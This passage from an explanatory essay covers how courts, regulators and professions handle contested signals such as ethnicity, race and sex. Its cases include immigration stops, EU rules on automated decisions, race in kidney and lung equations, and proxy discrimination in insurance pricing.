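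### Later statements and rulings

Kavanaugh returned to the subject in *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025), a Supreme Court case about sending the National Guard to Chicago. He wrote in a footnote that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". He was again writing only for himself, and the case did not require him to decide the point.

Justice Kavanaugh's footnote is difficult to reconcile with what he wrote in September. The legal scholar Dan Epps suggested that the two could be reconciled if "based on" means "based on alone", but in *Quick reactions to the National Guard ruling* (2025) he thought it more natural to say that a decision is based on any fact that was a relevant factor in it. In *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race, the Fourth Amendment* (2025), Epps considered whether the word "interior" might resolve the conflict,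 since *Brignoni-Ponce* was about stops near the Mexican border, but he was not convinced. Immigration officials treat anywhere within 100 miles of an external boundary, including Los Angeles and Chicago, as near the border for some purposes.

Kavanaugh's footnote cited *Whren v. United States*, a 1996 case in which the Court said that objections to racially selective enforcement belong under the guarantee of equal protection, not the Fourth Amendment. The citation suggests a way to separate two questions about a stop, though Kavanaugh did not say he meant this. The first is whether the officer has enough evidence for reasonable suspicion, which ethnicity may help establish. The second is whether equal protection allows the officer to use ethnicity at all.

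Lower courts have since found that agents probably did stop people because of ethnicity. In a March 2026 case about Somali and Latino residents of Minnesota, Judge Eric Tostrud found that the plaintiffs had made "a clear showing" of a policy allowing stops based on ethnicity or race without reasonable suspicion, according to News From The States. He still refused to issue an order against it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Judge Declines to Block DHS From Profiling Residents* (2026) reports that he found no immediate threat to the plaintiffs because the government was winding the operation down.

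Frimpong ruled again on 23 October 2026, after both sides had gathered more evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs could probably prove a policy of stopping people for looking Latino, or for looking Latino and working class. She relied on the Fourth Amendment and the Fifth, which limits racial discrimination by the federal government. One agent had testified that he would expect to find people without papers where "older Hispanic males" were hanging around.

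Under the order quoted in MyNewsLA's *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), an agent must look at the whole situation and "may not rely solely on" the fact that someone appears to be Latino and either working-class or low-income. The order does not apply at ports of entry and checkpoints. Judge Frimpong treated ethnicity and class as insufficient even together, so agents cannot justify a stop by combining the two. But the quoted sentence names fewer factors than her July 2025 order, and an agent could still look for a third.

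The government argued that it trains its agents to follow the law. Judge Frimpong replied that a "mountain of evidence" showed they did not follow it in practice, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*. Her ruling is preliminary, so it does not finally decide whether the policy existed. The Department of Homeland Security denies racial profiling, and the government has appealed.

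Two other California orders concern arrests without warrants, not ethnicity. *Federal judge restricts warrantless immigration arrests in Southern California* (ABC News, 2026) describes the one Frimpong's court issued in September 2026. The other, for the Central Valley, was on hold that month, according to *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm* (Bennett and Barajas, 2026).

### European rules on scores and profiles

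The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

A company could try to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that the bank had made the decision.

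The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's final step had counted, the applicant would have had little protection. The bank could have said that an employee made the decision, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, could have denied making any decision.

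This comes closer than the American rules to limiting a signal's weight, because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome, not on whether the bank can name another reason. But the Court did not say how strong the influence must be. The judgment would clearly cover a lender that refused, say, 95 percent of low scorers, but it might not cover one that refused 60 percent. The ruling also does not forbid credit scores, since companies can still use them under one of the exceptions.

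The EU's AI Act uses the word "solely" differently. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Its preamble says people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of traits that are not enough on their own. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

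In the American immigration cases, almost any further fact might count as the second factor, but the AI Act's exception requires a particular kind of fact. A prediction based on fifty personal traits would still be based solely on a profile, even if each trait made it more accurate. The rule doesn't cover the Los Angeles stops, but if it had, agents would have needed evidence of something the person had done, because ethnicity, language, place and work all describe the kind of person someone is.

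### Deciding again without the signal

A stricter test than any of these would allow a signal only if the decision would be the same without it. In the example, the chance is 26 percent with ethnicity and 14 percent without it, so the stop would satisfy a sole-factor rule but fail this test. If the agent had also seen the person run from a vehicle that had just crossed the border illegally, the stop would probably pass both.

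The removal test is much easier to apply to a formula than to a person, because anyone with access to the formula can delete the signal and recalculate. Loomis's trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and he may have been right, but he had already seen the score. Psychologists call the influence of an initial number on later judgments anchoring, and people are often unaware of it.

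The test amounts to a ban if it applies to every decision, because a signal that can never change an outcome is useless. A rule-maker could avoid this by applying the test only to decisions that hurt the person being assessed. A judge could then use a low risk score to keep an offender out of prison, but not a high one to send him there. Similarly, Australian insurance applicants may volunteer a favourable genetic test result, but insurers may not act on an adverse one. A rule-maker who wants the signal to work in both directions could instead limit how much it changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this for insurance prices by setting a minimum ratio between premiums.

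### Accuracy, discretion and the behaviour of judges

The best argument for a sole-factor rule is that a ban can exclude too much. If a witness says that a robber was tall, white and about 50, police who had to ignore ethnicity would waste time on the wrong people. In sentencing, judges estimated the risk of reoffending long before they had software for it. Without a score, a judge may rely on an impression that nobody can test and the defendant may never hear about, whereas the defence can at least dispute a score.

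That argument depends on decision-makers weighing the signal appropriately. *State v. Loomis*, a Harvard Law Review comment with the same title as the case, argues that Wisconsin's written warnings are unlikely to help judges do this. Judges learn from the warnings that studies have raised questions about race, but not which studies or how serious the problem is. Because the formula is secret, a judge who becomes more sceptical still can't work out how far to discount the score. Other states and professional bodies also encourage judges to use such tools, and people tend to defer to numbers that seem to come from experts.

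These reasons are plausible, but the comment does not test them on judges. Studies of how judges used risk scores suggest dangers other than deference. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, examined a Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but releases rose only slightly, and over time judges drifted back towards their old habits.

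In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report a similar result in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for some felony sentences. The scores influenced judges, with higher-scoring defendants receiving longer sentences and lower-scoring defendants shorter ones. This influence appeared to weaken over time, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Neither study tested written warnings like Wisconsin's, so such warnings may still make some difference.

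The Virginia judges also systematically gave young people lighter sentences than their scores implied. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The judges knew that youth predicted reoffending, but they also considered what young people deserved, and so gave up some of the accuracy that the scores were supposed to provide.

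## Replacing a contested signal with a less contested one

Rule-makers can avoid choosing between a contested signal and a worse prediction if they find another signal that predicts nearly as well and that fewer people object to. American kidney doctors looked for such a substitute in 2020, when they reconsidered a formula that used patients' race.

### How the kidney equation used race

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. To measure GFR directly, a clinic has to give the patient a substance and track how quickly the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

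Creatinine also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the kidneys. In the data behind the equation that American laboratories used from 2009, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, so the researchers added a multiplier for Black patients. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation was:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

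A 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 had an estimated GFR of 20.7 if he was Black and 17.8 if he was not. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20, so a Black man with this creatinine level had to wait until his kidneys got worse, while a non-Black man could start already.

An earlier equation, from 1999, added 21 percent for Black patients, and its developers attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that explanation a misconception without evidence. The difference in creatinine was in the data, but the explanation for it was mostly a guess, as with credit scores.

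### What the task force weighed

Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier ignores how much Black people differ from one another. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* adds that there was no standard way to apply the multiplier to multiracial patients. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) set up a task force, which heard from patients, clinicians and trainees and compared 26 ways of estimating GFR.

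The final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), lists six things the task force considered, including accuracy against measured GFR, whether laboratories could run the test, how diverse the people in the underlying data were, and what would happen to patients' care. Cynthia Delgado, a co-chair, said in the society's announcement that the task force's approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor" (ASN, 2021).

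The simplest option was to delete the multiplier, and some hospitals had already done so. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested this and other options on 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. They also refitted the 2009 equation to its original data without race, which changed all the other numbers in the formula. The refitted equation estimates the 55-year-old man's GFR at 19.1 whatever his race. A third option added cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does.

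| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Refitting the equation split the error between the two groups, but the gap between them was as wide as it was after deleting the multiplier. On average, the same creatinine level still corresponded to a different GFR in each group, so an equation that ignores race has to be wrong about at least one of them. Black participants made up 31.5 percent of the data used for refitting. When Inker and colleagues varied that share, the errors shifted from one group to the other and the gap stayed the same. The make-up of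 an old research sample therefore determined how the error was divided between the groups.

Cystatin C narrowed the gap because it added new information about each patient's kidneys. With both markers and no race, about 91 percent of estimates in each group fell within 30 percent of the measured rate. With the 2009 equation, the figure was 85 percent for Black patients and just under 90 percent for others. Adding race back to the two-marker equation raised the figure for others to 92 percent but lowered it for Black patients to 89 percent, so by this measure race added little once cystatin C was included.

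The task force recommended the creatinine equation for immediate use, even though it was the less accurate of the two, because every laboratory in the country could adopt it at once. It also called for a national effort to make cystatin C testing routine, especially to confirm results in people who have kidney disease or are at risk of it.

### Who gets the worse estimate

In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023), Paul Williams of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory argues that the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same directly measured GFR. He objects that the task force gave this up.

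A Black patient and a white patient who each have a measured GFR of 58 both have mild kidney disease. If each has the median error for their group, the old equation estimates the Black patient's GFR at 61.7 and the white patient's at 58.5, so the Black patient's disease goes unnoticed. The new creatinine equation estimates them at 54.4 and 61.9, so the white patient's disease goes unnoticed instead. The old equation treated the two groups less equally than Williams suggests, but he is right that the gap is wider with the new one.

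Williams cites a projection that the new formula would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. Inker and colleagues project a smaller drop among these adults, from 25.2 million to 22.0 million, and a rise from 4.6 million to 5.2 million among Black adults. Some people who lose the diagnosis may miss early treatment or receive drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys, and some who gain it may be refused drugs that would have helped them.

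The task force replied that the new equation is accurate enough and that its consequences do not fall disproportionately on any one group. This is partly a value judgment, since the task force preferred errors of similar size in both groups to a small error in one and a larger error in the other. Missing kidney disease may also do more harm to Black patients, who have a higher rate of kidney failure in the United States.

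A second reply is that the multiplier may not be accurate outside the populations it came from. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, found that removing the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black participants. But it also found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, with no such difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Williams's objection is therefore strong against the 2021 creatinine equation, which laboratories adopted first, but much weaker against the equation that uses both markers.

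### Giving back time on the transplant list

Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. From July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, required transplant centres to use race-free estimates of kidney function. From January 2023 it also required them to search the records of Black patients on their lists. If an old blood test gave an estimate of 20 or below when recalculated without the race multiplier, the patient's waiting time started from the date of that test.

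Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied kidney transplants after the wait-time modification policy began, among 181,314 candidates, 31 percent of them Black. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025, a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined. The change for all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000, too small to distinguish from chance.

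Some physicians took this as proof that helping Black patients had not disadvantaged anyone else. Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that Khazanchi was more careful and pointed out that more kidneys may have become available in those years. That explanation seems more likely. A donated kidney goes to one person, so if some candidates move up the list, others must move down relative to them, even if a growing supply hides the effect.

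The policy of restoring waiting time to Black kidney candidates depended on old medical records. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 eligible patients at a large transplant centre in Chicago. Of these, 109 got waiting time back, including one who got 21 years, while another 104 got none because the centre could not find a qualifying blood test. People who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have one, so the policy helped least those who had learned of their illness late. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, that transplants later declined because the policy was a one-time correction.

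There is little evidence for Obayemi and colleagues' claim that Black patients now qualify at the same stage of disease as everyone else. If the errors in the table held for very sick patients, Black patients would now qualify somewhat earlier than others with the same measured GFR. But only 14 of the 579 Black people in Inker and colleagues' test had a measured GFR below 30, too few to show how the equations compare near a GFR of 20.

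The centres could correct the waiting times only because they had recorded patients' race. Khazanchi and colleagues warned that efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the national kidney database would make it harder to monitor such inequities, Lapid reported for Reuters. A signal removed from a formula can stay in the records, and people will need it to check what the removal did.

### Lung tests without race

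KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of other specialties moving away from race-based tools. Lung function is the largest case after kidneys. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently the prediction also took race into account and was lower for Black patients, so a Black patient could have a smaller volume than a white patient and still count as normal.

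Diao, He and colleagues compared race-adjusted equations with race-neutral ones in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*. Both identified who had symptoms and predicted who would fall ill or die almost equally well. But the race-neutral equations raised diagnoses of nonobstructive impairment by 141 percent among Black people and cut them by 69 percent among white people. Switching to them could raise annual disability payments by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and lower them by $0.5 billion for white veterans. Firefighters need a minimum lung capacity, so some Black applicants who would have passed under the race-adjusted equations may now fail.

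Lung function equations could drop race without a substitute because race added almost nothing to predictions of illness. It did predict how much air healthy people in each group breathe out on average, but a lower average may partly reflect polluted air or poor childhood health. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* supports the change to race-neutral equations. At one hospital, Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the new equations went on to have lung function like that of patients who were abnormal under both methods. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both.

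### Adjusting test scores by race

The lung equations judged people against the average of their own racial group. American employment offices did something similar with job tests in the 1980s to help minority applicants. The US Employment Service encouraged state offices to report scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. A Black applicant who beat 60 percent of Black test-takers received the same score as a white applicant who beat 60 percent of the third group, although the white applicant usually had a higher raw score.

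In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended the practice on the grounds that a weak test screens out capable people in every group, but a larger share of them in lower-scoring groups. Suppose that Black applicants score one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, that scores correlate with job performance at 0.3, and that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. The gap in average performance is then only 0.3 of a standard deviation. If an employer sets the pass mark so that a fifth of white applicants pass, only 3 percent of Black applicants will pass, although 13 percent would do the job as well as the best-performing fifth of white applicants.

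The adjustment corrected for this, but it meant that an applicant could lose a job because of race to someone with a lower score, and so a lower predicted performance. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores, setting different pass marks or otherwise altering the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The National Football League's concussion settlement used race in the opposite direction. It pays retired players who have dementia, and doctors assessed their claims with memory and reasoning tests, often using norms that were lower for Black men. Suppose a score ten points below the norm counts as impaired, and the norm is 50 for white players and 45 for Black players. A score of 40 would then qualify a white player but not a Black one. The league defended such norms as established medical practice, which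 doctors used to avoid diagnosing dementia in healthy people.

Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The parties then agreed on race-free norms, which a federal judge approved in 2022. By that August, administrators had rescored the tests of 646 Black players, of whom 61 newly qualified for dementia awards and another 246 for further testing and care. The administrators needed to know how far each man had declined. His own score from before his football career would have shown this better than any group's average, but few of the retired players are likely to have had one.

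Adjustment by race helped Black job applicants and hurt Black football players. Americans ended both practices, so the objection can't have been only about which group lost.

### When a substitute exists

Replacing a contested signal works when someone can measure, without too much expense or effort, a variable closer to the cause of the outcome. Cystatin C meets that condition, but pension funds had no comparable replacement for sex. Reworking existing data is usually not enough, as the Federal Trade Commission found when it tried to narrow the racial gaps in credit scores.

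Car insurers can now use a phone app or a device in the car to record speed, hard braking, mileage and the time of each trip, a method they call telematics. Regulators barely questioned these trackers in the debates Kiviat studied, probably because the trackers record driving itself and the link between late braking and crashes needs no explanation. Drivers can also improve their scores by driving better, and most programmes are voluntary.

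Crashes are more frequent per mile late at night, so many insurance programmes that track driving mark down trips at those hours. A hospital cleaner on the night shift who drives home carefully at three in the morning then pays more because of a schedule her employer sets. The hour is an accurate signal and does describe her driving, but she can't be blamed for it. An insurer could leave out the hour and keep braking and speed, but its predictions would be somewhat less accurate because driving really is more dangerous at that time.

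Drivers can decline to share their data, but when careful drivers share theirs, premiums may rise for everyone who doesn't, including people who only dislike being tracked. The same can happen when people volunteer good genetic test results. People who value privacy will object more to this substitute than to a second blood test.

California has been slower than other states to allow telematics in car insurance pricing. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers there must base car premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. Assembly Bill 311 would amend that law to let insurers use telematics to set rates for drivers who agree to it, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026). The bill would limit use of the data to pricing private car insurance and add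 rules on consent and privacy. Its author, Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, says it will encourage safer driving.

The state's insurance department and consumer advocates oppose the bill over privacy, transparency and bias in pricing. In July 2026 the bill was before the state senate's privacy committee. Limits on sharing the data would address some of the privacy concerns but would not lower the cleaner's premium.

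## How a banned signal returns through proxies

When a law stops a car insurer from using sex to set prices, the insurer still knows each driver's job, car, postcode and age. Some of these facts differ between men and women, so they can act as proxies for sex and bring back part of the price difference the law was meant to remove. This can happen even if the insurer doesn't intend it and keeps no record of anyone's sex.

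### The arithmetic of leaving a signal out

Suppose that women cost a car insurer 400 a year and men 600, whatever their job. Women make up 90 percent of the drivers in one job and 10 percent in another. After a ban on using sex, the insurer deletes that column and charges each driver the average claims for their job, which are 420 in the mostly female job and 580 in the mostly male one. A driver's job has no effect on claims here, but it now changes the premium by 160.

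As before, Y is a driver's cost, X the permitted signals and D the contested one, which is now banned. A model that merely omits D charges this price:

price with D omitted = sum over d of E[Y | X, D = d] × P(D = d | X)

The first term is the expected cost of someone in group d with the permitted facts X. The second is the chance that a person with those facts belongs to group d. For the mostly female job, the sum is 400 × 0.9 + 600 × 0.1 = 420. The insurer does not need to calculate the second term, because the average claims for each job already reflect the share of women who do it.

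Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose replacing that second term with fixed weights, w(d), that do not depend on X:

corrected price = sum over d of E[Y | X, D = d] × w(d)

With equal weights, the price is 400 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.5 = 500 in both jobs.

| Driver | Expected cost | Price with sex omitted | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the mostly female job | 400 | 420 | 500 |
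| Man in the mostly female job | 600 | 420 | 500 |
| Woman in the mostly male job | 400 | 580 | 500 |
| Man in the mostly male job | 600 | 580 | 500 |

If the insurer merely omits sex, women pay 436 on average and men pay 564, so the ban leaves 128 of the original gap of 200. The woman in the mostly male job does worst, paying 180 more than her expected cost because most of her colleagues are men. Before the ban, she would have paid 400.

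*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives two conditions for a proxy to work this way. The permitted facts must carry some information about the banned fact, and the banned fact must still affect cost among people who share the permitted facts. If both jobs were half female, or if men and women in the same job cost the same, omitting sex would do no harm.

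The effect can also be small. In a public dataset of motor policies, Abootalebi and colleagues found that age was the only clear predictor of a driver's sex, and a weak one. They estimated that a ten-year difference in age changes the chance that a driver is a woman by less than three percentage points. If men cost 200 more to insure than women, that age difference would change the price by about 5 through its link to sex.

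### Proxies that also predict in their own right

In the example, an insurer could stop using occupation and lose nothing. Lindholm and colleagues give native language as a similar case, since in some places it reveals a person's race and otherwise does little to predict claims. Diabetes is a harder case because it raises health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. A model that omits ethnicity may therefore charge diabetics partly for their diabetes and partly for their likely ethnicity.

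Their correction is meant to keep a predictor's direct effect and remove its effect as a proxy for the banned trait. Their example uses invented health insurance data in which women claim more than men, and 85 percent of smokers are women, compared with 30 percent of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, it predicts 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers, so smokers pay 30 percent more. But smoking raises claims by only about 13 percent among women and 5 percent among men. Most of the surcharge is due to smokers being more likely to be women. The correction changes the predictions to 20.0 and 18.4, reducing the surcharge to about 9 percent.

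The correction can leave the insurer short of money. In this example, the corrected prices cover 110.8 claims when customers make 112. The insurer can make up the difference by raising the weight on women from 44.8 percent, their share of the policies, to 48.3 percent, or by adding about 1 percent to every price. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right. It also needs an expected cost for every combination of facts, and some of those costs may not exist. If a permitted fact is a degree from a girls' college, no data can show what a man with that degree would cost.

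Even after the correction, women pay 45.7 percent of the total although they hold 44.8 percent of the policies, because more of them smoke. Lindholm and colleagues do not count that as proxy discrimination, but people who want each group to pay the same on average will object. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), the same researchers describe a case where prices free of proxy discrimination fail all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups.

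An older proposal, *Wrong side of the tracks* (DeDeo, 2016), goes further and shows how to remove all correlation between a prediction and the protected category while losing as little accuracy as possible. In the smoking example, this would also remove the part of the gap that comes from smoking. DeDeo calls total decorrelation "at best a near-term solution" and would prefer models that let people investigate causes, such as whether squash players succeed in banking because squash reveals persistence or because rich families play squash.

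### Correcting for data nobody kept

To make the correction, an insurer has to know D, such as sex or ethnicity, for enough past customers to estimate what each group costs. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to protect people by not recording those traits. The insurer doesn't need to know the sex of the person it is quoting for, because everyone with the same X gets the same price. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog by a developer of insurance software, many British insurers complied with the EU ban by removing gender from their data altogether. That makes it hard to check for proxies.

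An insurer could ask only some customers for the protected fact. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), a follow-up to the original proposal, trains a neural network for cases where only some customers have disclosed it. This works best if those who disclose it resemble those who don't, but people who expect their answer to count against them may be the least willing to give it.

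Another option is to collect deliberately unreliable answers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) adapts the correction to data disguised to protect customers' privacy. In a simple version, each customer's phone would report their sex correctly with a probability of 75 percent and wrongly otherwise. In the mostly female job, 70 percent of the reports would then say "woman". The insurer could not trust any single report, but it would know the error rate and could work out that the true share was 90 percent. The average cost would be about 407 for people reported as women and 450 for people reported as men, and only true averages of 400 and 600 would produce those figures. In a small sample, however, random errors would affect the result much more than they would if the reports were accurate.

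Researchers often have only the neighbourhood as an indicator of a person's ethnicity. Car insurers routinely use postcodes to set prices, and City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study that found evidence of proxy discrimination in motor insurance, with higher prices for young members of one minority group. When the consultancy Webber Phillips reported an ethnic penalty in British car insurance, the Association of British Insurers said the firm had "no understanding of how car insurers price their policies", according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

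*Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a later study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, compares premiums collected from insurers with census data for small areas. This avoids asking policyholders about their ethnicity, but it can't fully replace individual data, because white residents of areas with many minority residents also pay the local prices. Comparing areas also can't show whether two neighbours with the same driving record get different quotes.

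### British car quotes after the ban on sex

The EU's ban on pricing by sex let economists look for proxies in a real insurance market. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban took effect in December 2012. The quotes covered six occupations, some mostly male and some mostly female, and four ages, all in one area. If insurers were using occupation as a proxy for sex, quotes for people in mostly male jobs should have risen relative to quotes for people in mostly female jobs.

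McDonald found this pattern among young drivers, where it would be expected because the cost of insuring men and women differs most at young ages. The study is small and covers one area, which may not represent the country. But a general rise or fall in premiums would not explain why quotes for mostly male and mostly female jobs moved apart.

The industry denied using occupation as a stand-in for sex. The ratings agency Fitch had already defended pricing by occupation soon after the ban, in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. It argued that a person's job is related to how, when and how much they drive. In a 2011 survey, mobile disco owners, who drive home late at night, paid the most. In the same survey, ship pilots, who were mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, who were mostly women.

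Fitch was right that occupation can predict claims independently of sex. But the survey is poor evidence about proxies, because insurers in 2011 could still put sex directly into their models and didn't need occupation to stand in for it. Better evidence would compare the weight on occupation before and after sex was removed.

The denial and McDonald's finding can both be true. A company that deletes the gender column and refits its model will charge more for mostly male jobs even if nobody there is thinking about sex. *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2015) uses a car insurer's data to compare a model that merely omits gender with a benchmark in which other variables could not stand in for it. It concludes that omitting gender, the usual industry approach, probably lets proxies affect prices for younger and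 older drivers.

A difference in quotes does not by itself show that insurers are using a proxy. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reported that in early 2025, drivers who chose the title "Mr" got higher quotes than others of the same age. Two comparison sites told the magazine that insurers don't use titles directly to set prices. Men may drive more powerful cars or have more convictions, and insurers may charge more for either. A test for a proxy effect has to compare people with similar cars and convictions, as McDonald did when he varied occupation and age.

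### What the insurer meant, or what the price does

Courts have two main tests for a neutral signal that burdens one group. The first, an intent test, holds the decision-maker liable only if it chose the signal because of its connection with the group. American constitutional law has worked this way since 1976, when the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* that a law's unequal effect on racial groups does not by itself make it unconstitutional. Under such a test, an insurer barred from pricing by sex would be liable if it used shoe size to get around the ban, but not if it simply deleted sex from its data and refitted its model, although the new prices might separate men from women just as effectively.

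A disparate impact test starts from a practice's effect. The US Supreme Court adopted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. A power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that either measured the ability to do the work. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice burdens a protected group more than others. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

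European law has a similar rule against what it calls indirect discrimination, with a defence for practices that serve a legitimate aim. After the EU court ruled against pricing by sex in 2011, but before the ban took effect, the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that an insurer charging builders more might break this rule because most builders are men, even if builders crashed more often.

The insurer would defend its prices in the two-job example by pointing out that people in the mostly male job cost 580 on average. A court that accepted this would have to accept every effective proxy, since a proxy works by predicting. A better test is whether occupation still predicts claims among people of the same sex. In the two-job example it doesn't, so the defence fails. In the smoking example it does, so the insurer could justify a surcharge of about 9 percent, but not 30 percent. The Federal Trade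 Commission ran this kind of check when it added race to its model of credit scores and found only a small proxy effect.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American federal agencies have largely stopped using the disparate-impact test. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then told its staff to close cases based only on disparate impact by the end of September.

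The agencies also began to change their regulations. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its rule against practices with unjustified racial effects in programmes it funds. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulations.

These changes have different effects because the test has a different legal basis in each area. Workers can still bring their own suits against employers, since Congress wrote the test into Title VII and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that reading by deleting its regulations. The Justice Department's repeal of its rule for funded programmes matters more. The Court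 had decided in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under such rules, so only the department could enforce it.

Critics of the test argue that it pushes organisations towards the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results can protect itself by making the results equal, which means paying attention to everyone's race. They can point to New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had expected promotion sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009. Critics also say that groups can differ for many reasons besides discrimination, so employers should not have to justify their methods just because results are unequal.

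Supporters reply that unequal results only start a case, and that an employer with a good reason for its practice should win. They add that motives are hard to prove, and that a pointless requirement can keep applicants out whether or not the company intends it to. The argument about motives is stronger when a model chooses the signals. There may be nobody at an insurer who knows why a variable received a large weight, so there may be no motive to find.

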